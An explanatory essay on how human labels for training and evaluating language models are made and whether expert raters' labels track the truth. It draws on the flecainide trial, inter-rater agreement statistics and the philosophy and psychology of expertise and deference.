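# Expert and crowd raters: whether deferring to experts makes labels track the truth

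## What a rater's label says, and when it is true

A large language model is a program that produces text, and people shape what it produces by judging its answers. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then score its answers to set questions, adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, and test it on questions it has not seen. At some point a person has to decide what a good answer looks like. The recorded judgement is a label, such as "correct", "criterion met" or "answer A is better". A reference label is one used as the standard for scoring a model or another rater. Much of the literature calls it "ground truth", which implies that the label is true, but whether it is true is the question here.

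Some labels come from crowd raters, whom companies hire without regard to their knowledge of the subject. Others come from experts, people whose judgements in a domain are more accurate than most people's, whether or not they hold a credential. Developers often use experts for medical or legal questions, hoping to get more accurate labels. Whether they do depends partly on what a label means.

### How labels reach a model

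The simplest way to score a model's answer is to compare it with an answer key. If the question is 17 × 24, the key holds 408, and a program returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because the program gives the same answer the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game as long as passing the check is the goal. Helpfulness in an open-ended conversation usually can't be checked this way.

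For longer answers, developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics in testing and training; in the most fine-grained ones, the grader decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, not how well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a full example. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours, given his blood values. An answer gets 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the bicarbonate deficit at first, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data accurately, and 2 for interpreting the deficit. It loses 1 point if it doesn't mention the danger of overcorrection.

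A common scoring rule adds the weights of the criteria that apply to an answer and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which is 22 here. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. Suppose an answer uses the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends giving the whole calculated deficit of 780 mEq at once, with no warning. It scores (5 + 3 − 1) / 22, or about 0.32.

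The remaining route is a preference comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) includes a pair of answers about the difference between birding and bird watching, and the reference label marks the answer that compares the two directly as better than the one that does not. Developers collect many such choices and, as *RubricHub* (2026) describes, use them to train a reward model, a second program that scores new answers in the raters' place.

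All of these depend on human judgement, though sometimes indirectly. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the bicarbonate criteria from a reference answer, which they used in place of an expert. Another model then did the grading.

### A report about a rater, or a statement about the world

Any label can be read as rater-relative or as truth-tracking. A rater-relative label is right by definition if it reports what the chosen rater, or pool of raters, judged. A truth-tracking label would have been different if the fact had been different. Labels can be right most of the time without tracking the truth. If most answers are safe, a rater who marks every answer "safe" will be right about most of them, but would have marked a dangerous answer the same way.

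A well-known episode in cardiology shows how far the two readings can differ. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills. Suppressing the extra beats therefore looked sensible, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a paper in social epistemology, recounts. The drug flecainide suppresses them, and according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US drug regulator approved it in 1985 for a related rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later tested flecainide and a sister drug, encainide, in patients with frequent extra beats after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 755 patients received one of the drugs and 743 received a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed the extra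 beats, patients taking them were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so the investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean of ten months.

Suppose someone had asked a cardiologist in 1986 to label the advice "give this patient flecainide", and the cardiologist had marked it safe. "A cardiologist judged this safe" would have been true then and would still be true now. "This is safe" was false for patients like those in the trial, and it was false before anyone had counted the deaths. (Not everyone was confident at the time. Early safety data had already linked the drug to dangerous rhythms in people with heart disease, which is why the trial took place.)

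If a crowd rater had given the label instead of the cardiologist, the record would read "a crowd rater judged this safe", which is the same kind of statement about a different person. The cardiologist's label may well be much better evidence about the drug, since training and experience can give good reasons to defer, but it is still only evidence, and the cardiologist could be wrong.

Experts can also be too cautious. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors later extended the trial's result to many heart patients who differed greatly from its participants, such as people with stable coronary disease and good heart function. Their evidence is mostly observational, and they present it as a reason for new trials. A physician who now labels flecainide "unsafe" for such a patient is also reporting a judgement that no decisive trial has tested.

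Modern test sets have the same structure. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of medical advice from 100 consultation cases. Three physicians each rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale of benefit and harm, and an action counted as severe only if all three said so. By this measure, some AI systems gave advice with potential for severe harm in as many as 24.6% of cases. No patient followed the advice, so the figure reflects what the physicians expected to help or hurt, and Wu and colleagues themselves call the harm ratings subjective. It is hard to see what else they could have done, since running a trial for every action would be impractical.

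When someone does run the trial, the result is an outcome label, which is a reference label determined by a later event or an independent check. Deaths in a trial, a biopsy or a computer-checked proof can each supply one.

### Is there a fact to find?

So before asking who should label an item, it helps to ask whether there is a fact about it that doesn't depend on the raters. Items fall into three kinds.

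Anyone can check some facts without a rater. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example of whether a piece of output is valid JSON, a standard data format, which a program can test. Whether a drug raises mortality is another such fact, although checking it takes years. For these items, "more accurate" has its ordinary meaning, that a larger share of the labels match the outcome, so developers can compare experts and crowd raters directly on that share. The check itself may be imperfect. *The problem with the 'truth'*, on endometriosis, points out that surgery and tissue examination, the traditional reference for that disease, have known limits.

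At present, people can establish other facts only through trained judgement. To diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, haematologists look at a smear of bone marrow and decide which cells are plasma cells. The cells range by degrees from normal to highly abnormal, and the smear alone provides no other way to classify them. One rater can still be closer to the fact than another, but nobody can count the errors directly. Researchers have to infer accuracy from other signs, such as whether the rater gives the same answer on a second look, or whether the labels predict what later happens to the patient. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) recommends that sort of predictive test for labels in education. A better laboratory test can also make such labels directly checkable.

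Finally, expert convention or someone's preference settles some questions. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria, a diagnosis of myeloma requires at least 10% clonal plasma cells, a threshold that experts chose on a continuous scale. A rater who thinks the threshold is 15% is wrong about the criteria, and "more accurate" here means more faithful to the rule in force. Experts tend to know such rules better. With preferences, accuracy means correctly reporting what a named group of people want, and experts may have no advantage. For example, patients are the right people to ask whether they would rather read a blunt reply or a gentle one.

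A single item often mixes all of these. In the bicarbonate rubric, anyone can check that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780. Whether 150 mEq is a prudent first dose is a matter of trained judgement, at least until a trial compares doses. The weights, 5 points for the dose and 2 for interpreting the deficit, are a convention. So whether physicians would label more accurately should be asked separately for each criterion, and the answer may well differ.

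### The view that medical ground truth is a social product

Trained judgement is not cleanly separate from convention. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, examines the plasma cell case and concludes that the reference labels are a "contingent social artifact". The argument draws on Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that scientific facts come out of "thought collectives", communities with shared instruments and unspoken standards. Gitau holds that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

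The usual ways of making a dataset hide this. If one person labels everything, the model learns that person's version of the standard. A majority vote removes the evidence that a cell was borderline, and merging data from several hospitals mixes their local habits without recording which came from where. Gitau grants that a model that scores 94% against such labels has achieved something, but it has not matched clinical reality 94% of the time. Correctness here means "coherence with a professional standard", which can change.

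Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, extend the claim to every reference dataset, including those that come from instruments. Their best example is a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous on the authority of a field guide. The guide also included species of unknown edibility, and whoever built the dataset labelled those "poisonous" without recording which they were. Högberg and colleagues reject the view of the expert as an oracle who is always right or as a neutral sensor. Medical experts disagree with one another, and with themselves when they see the same case twice.

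A realist can accept nearly all of this and still resist the conclusion, because disagreement shows that experts are fallible, not that there is no truth for them to get wrong. Högberg and colleagues ask whether the mushroom decision might have introduced errors, which only makes sense if a mushroom is poisonous or harmless regardless of what the dataset lists. Gitau, too, calls it "defensible" to assume that each cell has a true class, and worries about missed diagnoses, which are hard to describe without assuming that a disease was present.

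Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to write the realist position down. They treat a label as a measurement:

label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the item, β is error that comes from the item itself (a blurred image, an ambiguous sentence), ρ is a rater's stable tendency to err, and σ is temporary noise from causes such as tiredness. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a rater without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while a knowledgeable rater gets it right both times. The difference between them is ρ, which hiring experts should reduce. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues let μ differ from rater to rater, and they propose a statistical test of whether a shared μ or a rater-specific one suits a given task.

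The realist reply is useful in practice because it allows some labels to be better than others. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about inflammation at the roots of teeth, cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against microscopic examination of the tissue, so it picks up 27 of every 100 cases that the microscope confirms. Even if a research team documented exactly who made that label and how, as Högberg and colleagues would wish, the label would still miss most cases of the disease.

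If cells shade into one another, the realist has to concede that there may be no fact about some borderline cells beyond how the experts' standard classifies them. Gitau is probably right about those cells. But how the patient fares is still a fact, and labels that predict it better are better evidence, regardless of their social history.

### Agreement rate and kappa

Outcome labels are scarce, so people who build datasets usually report how far their raters agree. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judgements match. Kappa corrects that share for the matches that chance alone would produce. Take two physicians who each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe (the numbers are invented):

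| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, an agreement rate of 0.90. But each of them says "safe" 90% of the time. If they marked answers at random at those rates, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

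κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and negative values mean less. If the physicians had split their answers evenly, with 45 in each agreeing cell and 5 in each of the others, the agreement rate would still be 0.90, but the rate expected by chance would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa doesn't depend on whether the answers were in fact safe. If 20 of the 85 answers that both physicians passed would have injured a patient, kappa would still be 0.44. In the terms of Chew and colleagues, adding raters can average away ρ and σ, provided the raters' errors are independent and don't tend in the same direction, but β stays in every label, and raters can agree perfectly even when β is large. Two cardiologists in 1986 could have agreed completely about flecainide and both been wrong. Agreement matters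 more when a convention or preference settles the question, because the label may be meant to report the raters' shared view.

The same caution applies when the second rater is a machine. Wu and colleagues used an automatic grader to decide which actions a model's reply had recommended, and it agreed with physicians at a weighted kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between the physicians themselves. This is good evidence that the grader classifies replies about as physicians do, but it is not evidence about whether the recommended actions would help anyone. Plesner and colleagues say that an "oracle" that always returns the true verdict is unattainable, and they warn that agreement with their own reference judges, which are language models, does not establish correctness. Thomas and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating a kappa above 0.8 as a pass mark and use low values to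 find the items and definitions on which raters disagree.

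## When to defer to an expert, and how to tell who is one

Raters can agree and all be wrong, so a dataset builder needs a reason other than agreement to believe them. But the builder usually can't judge the items. Someone who assembles medical questions for a language model may never have treated a patient, and hires physicians for that reason. When the builder accepts their labels, he or she defers to them, adopting a judgement because it is the physician's, without weighing the underlying evidence. Philosophers have worked out fairly carefully when deference is reasonable. Psychologists have studied the related question of what sort of work makes people good judges.

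### Why deference can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by noting that people believe many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that relativity is correct. Checking all of them would take many lifetimes, and some people lack the ability to check some of them. Hardwig proposes that B can have good reason to believe a claim if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe it. B needs evidence that A has done the inquiry the question calls for, but doesn't need to have A's evidence or even understand it.

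Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, nobody would know the paper's result.

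A layperson who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. On Hardwig's account, the layperson may raise objections, but the expert has to decide whether they are good ones, because only someone with the training can tell. But a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer on finding that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement where possible.

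Hardwig defines experts as people who have inquired at length, whether or not their views are true. Hardwig claims greater accuracy for them only where long inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. The cardiologists of 1986 had inquired at length into irregular heartbeats, but treating patients one at a time was not an effective way to find out whether flecainide kept patients alive.

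### Pre-emption and the track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues for a very demanding form of deference. An epistemic authority is a source whose judgement a person has good reason to put in place of their own. According to Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something replaces the person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who knows they are late but accepts the authority of traffic law stops because the law requires it, and doesn't weigh being late against the law.

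What makes this reasonable, for Zagzebski, is a conscientious judgement that one is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out oneself. The main argument for going all the way to replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz:

1. On some range of questions, a layperson knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than the layperson does.
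2. Suppose the layperson still forms an opinion first, and gives the authority's opinion some extra weight whenever the two differ.
3. Sometimes the extra weight is enough, and the layperson adopts the authority's answer. In those cases the layperson errs only as often as the authority.
4. Sometimes it isn't enough, and the layperson's own answer stands. In those cases the layperson errs more often than the authority.
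5. The layperson's overall record is therefore worse than the authority's. To match it, the layperson has to let the authority's judgement replace their own every time.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. A layperson gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no items right, a physician gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. On average they will disagree on 34 items, and the physician will be right on 27 of those and the layperson on 7. A layperson who always defers gets 90 right. One who holds out on half of the disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right, gets only 80. (Raz has the layperson erring at their usual rate when they hold out. In this example the rate is far worse than usual, 27 errors in every 34 disagreements, since a disagreement is itself a sign that the weaker judge has slipped.)

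Zagzebski also cites experiments on prediction in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. People tend to guess green on 75% of the trials, which makes them right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Rats choose green on every trial and are right 75% of the time. Zagzebski concludes that someone who has identified an expert should always follow that expert.

### The expert as an adviser

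Lackey calls the spirit of this argument "highly intuitive" but thinks it fails for two reasons. First, a person could follow an authority every time without setting aside what else they know, by treating the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh it. They would get the same 90 items right. Second, it would be better to follow the authority except when what the authority says is highly doubtful. Suppose that in 4 of the 34 disagreements the physician makes an obvious mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point, and that a layperson who overrules the physician on just those 4 is right about 3 of them. The layperson's score rises from 90 to 92. But to notice the mistakes, the layperson has to use the knowledge that pre-emption requires them to set aside.

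Zagzebski replies that a physician who gives outrageous advice stops being an authority for the patient. A patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour trusts their own belief about pills more than their belief that the physician is a good guide. Lackey answers that a patient who checks the advice against background knowledge is weighing evidence. That seems right, and it reduces pre-emption to little more than a recommendation to give experts a great deal of weight.

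Lackey also objects to pre-emption itself. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best route to the truth, and pre-emption would then make it rational to believe them. Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also titled *Epistemic Authority*, points out that this objection works only if believing someone to be superior is enough to make them an authority. If an authority must actually be better placed, the leaders don't qualify. Jäger concedes that this doesn't help the person who has to choose. Another objection is that two authorities may contradict each other, and a follower who has set aside everything else has no basis for choosing between them. A follower who eventually loses faith in an authority also has a problem, because they had no reason to gather other evidence while deferring.

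Lackey argues instead that an expert is always an adviser, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others, though often a strong one. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is a passing remark by a competent colleague, who didn't mention the test results or the reasoning. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert because she can't answer any questions about it.

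A dataset builder who has only a bare label is in roughly the same position as Matilda. If a user of the dataset asks why an item is labeled "unsafe", the builder can't say. Asking raters for a sentence or two of explanation gives the builder reasons to weigh, and to re-examine after losing confidence in a rater. The adviser model is less useful for deciding which raters to hire. Lackey suggests that even when people can't tell which expert is more reliable, they can tell who explains clearly and listens well. Those are good qualities in a hospital ethics consultant, but a rater who has them can still label a dangerous dose as safe.

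The debate over pre-emption is still open. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people have towards better-placed judges if they reject pre-emption, and Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption against Lackey. Some of the critics whom Jäger surveys accept it in special cases, such as when a layperson is completely clueless and the authority is known to be very reliable. Quite a few dataset builders are in that position. The remaining cases depend on whether the layperson knows something that the expert hasn't already taken into account, which is easier to see in terms of probability.

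### Deference as a rule about probabilities

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In formal work, to treat someone as an expert on a claim is to follow this rule:

P(claim | expert's credence in the claim is x) = x

If all a builder learns is that a physician is 80% confident that a dose is safe, the builder becomes 80% confident too. Lackey could accept this rule for a sufficiently good adviser. Pre-emption requires something stronger, that the builder's own reasons, r, make no further difference:

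P(claim | expert's credence in the claim is x, and r) = x

This holds if the physician has already considered r and given it the right weight, because adding r to the physician's judgment would then count it twice. If the physician has never heard of r, there is no reason to expect the stronger rule to hold. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with an independent supporting reason makes a claim more probable than the authority's belief alone. The argument is right about reasons that are new to the authority, but it seems too strong as a general statement, since it fails when the authority's confidence already reflects the reason.

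A layperson often can't tell which situation they are in. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly one leg at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet along a different line, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his reasons, but he eventually followed the instructions.

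In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes database-experts, who deserve deference because they have more information, from analyst-experts, who deserve it because they are better at judging what a given piece of information supports. A night nurse who has watched a patient for eight hours is a database-expert about that patient. A cardiologist who reads the same heart tracing as everyone else in the room, but reads it better, is an analyst-expert. Thomas Grundmann, quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), likewise traces superior judgement to two independent factors, the evidence a person has and how well they reason from it.

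The rule for an analyst-expert is slightly different, because the expert may lack some of the evidence, e:

P(claim | e, and expert's credence in the claim given e is x) = x

In other words, tell the expert what you know, and then defer to what the expert makes of it.

Labelling mostly needs analysts. Everyone who labels an item sees the same question and answer, so no rater has private information about the case. Raters do differ in background knowledge, such as which drugs interact, and in that sense a physician is also a database-expert. But a rater with reference works can look up many of these facts and will still differ from the physician in judgement.

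Physicians do better than laypeople at the bedside partly because they can gather information by examining the patient, asking questions and seeing the patient again later. A written case allows none of this, so a physician with excellent results in practice may have a smaller advantage as a rater, and nobody can tell from the physician's reputation how much smaller. The rule for analysts also suggests that a builder who knows something relevant about an item, such as that a model's answer cites a study that doesn't exist, should tell the rater before the rater judges it.

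Real experts don't fit either rule exactly. Many are overconfident, and if a physician who says "90% sure" is right 75% of the time, it is sensible to read her 90% as 75%. Calibration, the match between how confident a rater is and how often the rater is right, is not sufficient. TU Delft's *Which score do you think is more important?*, from a course on using expert judgement, pairs a calibration score with an information score, because an expert should ideally do well on both. If 90% of a set of answers are safe, a rater who gives every answer a 90% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the builder identify the dangerous ones. Most labelling forms record only "safe" or "unsafe", without a credence, so the builder has to find out from results how often each label is correct.

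### Five kinds of evidence about a rater

All of this assumes that the builder has found an expert. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice could find one. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people do, has a substantial body of true beliefs in absolute terms, and can use them to answer new questions. An expert also normally knows the state of the evidence and what other researchers make of it, but someone can know all of that and still be wrong on the main questions. Goldman calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense, which isn't enough for labelling.

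In Goldman's account, a novice choosing between two rival experts can use five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A builder hiring a rater faces a similar problem but has some advantages that the novice lacks.

Experts' arguments are the first evidence to consider. A novice usually can't assess an expert's premises, or how strongly they support the conclusion, but can see how an exchange between two experts goes. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman also allows that quick, smooth answers might indicate mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. A builder can easily collect arguments by interviewing applicants or asking for written reasons. A non-specialist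 can check the parts that need no training, such as whether the arithmetic is right and whether a cited guideline exists. Beyond that, the builder is grading style, and a language model may have helped with the style of reasons written at home.

Agreement from other experts is cheap to collect as well, since the builder only has to give several applicants the same items. Goldman shows when it should count. Let H be the claim that a dose is safe, and suppose that two physicians, X and Y, both believe it. How far this supports H depends on how much likelier their shared belief is if H is true than if H is false. That ratio splits into two parts:

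[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

Suppose X accepts 80% of safe doses and 20% of dangerous ones. The left-hand part is then 4, which raises a builder's confidence from 50% to 80%. If Y is equally good and errs independently, the right-hand part is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to about 94%. But if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand part is 1. Confidence then stays at 80%, and adding a hundred more physicians like Y wouldn't change it. This can happen even if Y isn't copying X. Goldman notes that people in one field often take their views from a common third party, and physicians who learned from the same textbook may repeat its mistakes.

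Credentials are the easiest evidence to obtain, because a builder can look up a medical licence in minutes. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners regard as fundamental. If the examiners are wrong about something, they will certify people who share the error. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials are common but, according to Dawes, the evidence of real expertise is weak. People can also have expertise without credentials. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* cites the AIDS activists of ACT UP and argues that groups without credentials can successfully challenge experts even on highly technical matters, though only with a lot of organisation and within narrow limits.

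A credential can still be evidence of expertise if the experts who grant it have a track record of getting things right that outsiders have verified. When those experts train and certify others, it is reasonable to infer that the trainees have picked up some of the same ability.

As for interests, Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the research funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of the research funded by drug companies. A builder can ask raters to disclose such ties. Biases that run through a whole profession are harder to see, because other experts will share them. For example, any physician hired to judge whether a chatbot's advice could replace a consultation has a stake in the answer. The way a builder pays raters can also create interests. Raters paid per item gain by hurrying, and raters paid a bonus for matching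 the majority gain by guessing what the majority will say.

### Why track record is the strongest evidence

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because they compare what the expert said with what turned out to be true. Arguments, endorsements and diplomas depend instead on the expert's own performance or on somebody's opinion of the expert.

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's answers to questions the novice could not have answered, because a statement can be out of a novice's reach at one time and within it at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a person who can't fix an air conditioner can tell that it is blowing cold air again after a repair. And when an expert repeatedly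 picks the right treatment out of thousands, luck stops being a plausible explanation.

The novice has to be able to check the outcome, because otherwise the score measures something other than accuracy. If a builder tests applicants against a senior physician's answer key, a score of 95% shows only that the applicant agrees with the physician 95% of the time. If the physician would have approved flecainide, the test rewards applicants for approving it too. Testing applicants against labels based on actual outcomes avoids this.

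Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable in practice, since a juror can't go out and investigate the expert witnesses. A dataset builder is better off. The builder can create a track record, by giving applicants some items with known outcomes before hiring them. A few things can spoil the test:

- *Too few items.* An applicant who gets 45 of 50 right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 right out of 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%.
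- *Too few dangerous ones.* An applicant who marks everything "safe" would then pass, so the builder should score the safe and the unsafe answers separately.
- *Famous ones.* Cardiologists now learn about flecainide in training. Labelling it correctly for a patient with a recent heart attack shows memory, which is useful, but doesn't show how the cardiologist would have judged it beforehand. Recent or unpublished outcomes make a better test of judgement.

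### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Some fields don't supply outcomes of this sort. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an ordinary adult can check, as car repair does, and "subtle" if it doesn't. A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors run. A field that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island, where a person needs expertise to tell who else has it. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks every academic discipline is at least subtle, which would make it hard for a dean to judge job candidates in someone else's department.

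Outsiders' ability to judge work in a field can change. Nguyen lists number theory as plausibly subtle, because a good proof and mechanically generated garbage look alike to an outsider. Outsiders can now tell them apart with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, although confirming that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended still takes some expertise.

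Nguyen thinks experts on islands can still be useful, because most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. Someone with a partial grasp of ethics can notice that an adviser keeps raising objections that, on reflection, are better than their own arguments. That gives them good reason to rate the adviser above themselves, even without an outside test.

This way of choosing experts works only for people who start out roughly on the right track. Selfish people will find that a philosopher who defends selfishness explains their intuitions very well. Each expert they choose then confirms the outlook that led to the choice, and nothing outside that outlook can correct it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. For the same reason, people with different moral outlooks will never agree on a licence for moral experts.

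A conservative builder and a progressive builder might each want expert labels on whether a model's moral advice is sound. Each interviews moral philosophers in good faith and hires the ones who seem wisest. The two panels will probably produce different labels, and each panel will look excellent to the builder who chose it. Agreement within each panel may well be high, because the builder selected for it. There may be a fact about which panel is closer to the truth, but the hiring process gives nobody a way to find out, so labels like these are best described as relative to the raters who gave them.

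Many fields are partly cut off in this way but are not islands. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where outsiders could in principle have checked the work but found it very hard in practice. Much medical advice is similar, because its results are visible eventually, but often only in a large trial.

### When experience produces skill

Even where outcomes exist, an expert may never have learned from them. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled intuition in firefighters and others, spent years trying to work out where they differed. They reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Intuitive judgements deserve trust when the environment is regular enough for observable cues to predict what will happen, and the person has practised in it for a long time with prompt, clear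 feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions fairly well. Some can spot a dangerous infection in a premature baby before blood tests come back positive, even if they struggle to say how. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters may have decades of experience, but they can learn little from it because the cues they rely on predict very little. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because such people can be just as confident as the nurses.

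People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and didn't wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Flecainide caused a milder version of this problem. Doctors who prescribed it got prompt, clear feedback from the heart tracing that the extra beats had gone, but the extra deaths showed up only in the trial.

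James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) compared professions. Studies had generally found good performance among weather forecasters, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Shanteau attributed the difference to the tasks. The successful groups mostly judge stable things, face similar problems repeatedly, and find out how they did. The unsuccessful groups mostly judge human behaviour and often get no usable feedback. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists, depending on what the researchers had asked them to do, so "are physicians good judges?" is too general a question for a builder to ask. Kahneman and Klein similarly call expertise "fractionated" when professionals are skilled at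 some of their tasks but not others, and they note that professionals may not know which are which.

Kahneman later gave a medical example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Anaesthetists see the effects of their work within minutes, while radiologists hear little about whether their diagnoses were correct, and less about the abnormalities they missed. Anaesthetists are therefore in a better position to develop good intuitions, even though both are highly trained physicians. This matters for datasets of medical images, because radiologists are the obvious people to hire as raters. They may well be the best available, but on this argument their training and years of practice aren't enough to show how accurate they are.

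The best-known numbers come from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which analyzes some 82,000 probability forecasts, collected over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, roughly no change, an increase or a decrease. On average the experts did about as well as someone who assigns the same probability to each outcome, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists had much more information about their own region, the mark of Hall's database-expert, but forecast it no better than experts from other fields did.

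Some people can forecast politics. From 2011, Tetlock and colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Most questions resolved within a year, and the volunteers could see their scores. Some were consistently better than others. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next at about 0.65, far too high to be luck. The organisers identified the best forecasters by their scores, and many of them had no professional background in the subject. This is the clearest evidence for Goldman's view that track record is a better guide to expertise than credentials, though the questions were short-range, and a good record on them may not carry over to forecasts ten years out.

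### Deciding whether a credential is enough

A credential predicts accuracy, then, when the people who hold it have regularly made the same kind of judgement, in a setting where the cues are informative, and have found out before long whether they were right. It also helps if outsiders have at some point checked the results of those who do the certifying. For a given kind of item, a builder could proceed like this:

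1. Write down what would make the label true. If the answer is a rule that experts have adopted, a credential showing that someone knows the rule may be enough. If it is somebody's preference, ask that person.
2. If it is a fact about the world, name an outcome that would reveal it and that a non-specialist could check. If no such outcome exists, even through a linked field, record the labels as the judgement of a named panel, and keep the panel's reasons.
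3. Ask how often holders of the credential make this exact judgement at work, and how soon they learn the result. Make sure that the feedback concerns the outcome in step 2 and not a stand-in for it.
4. Test some credentialed applicants on items with known outcomes, next to some people without the credential. If the credentialed group is clearly more accurate, defer to it on items of that kind, and only that kind.
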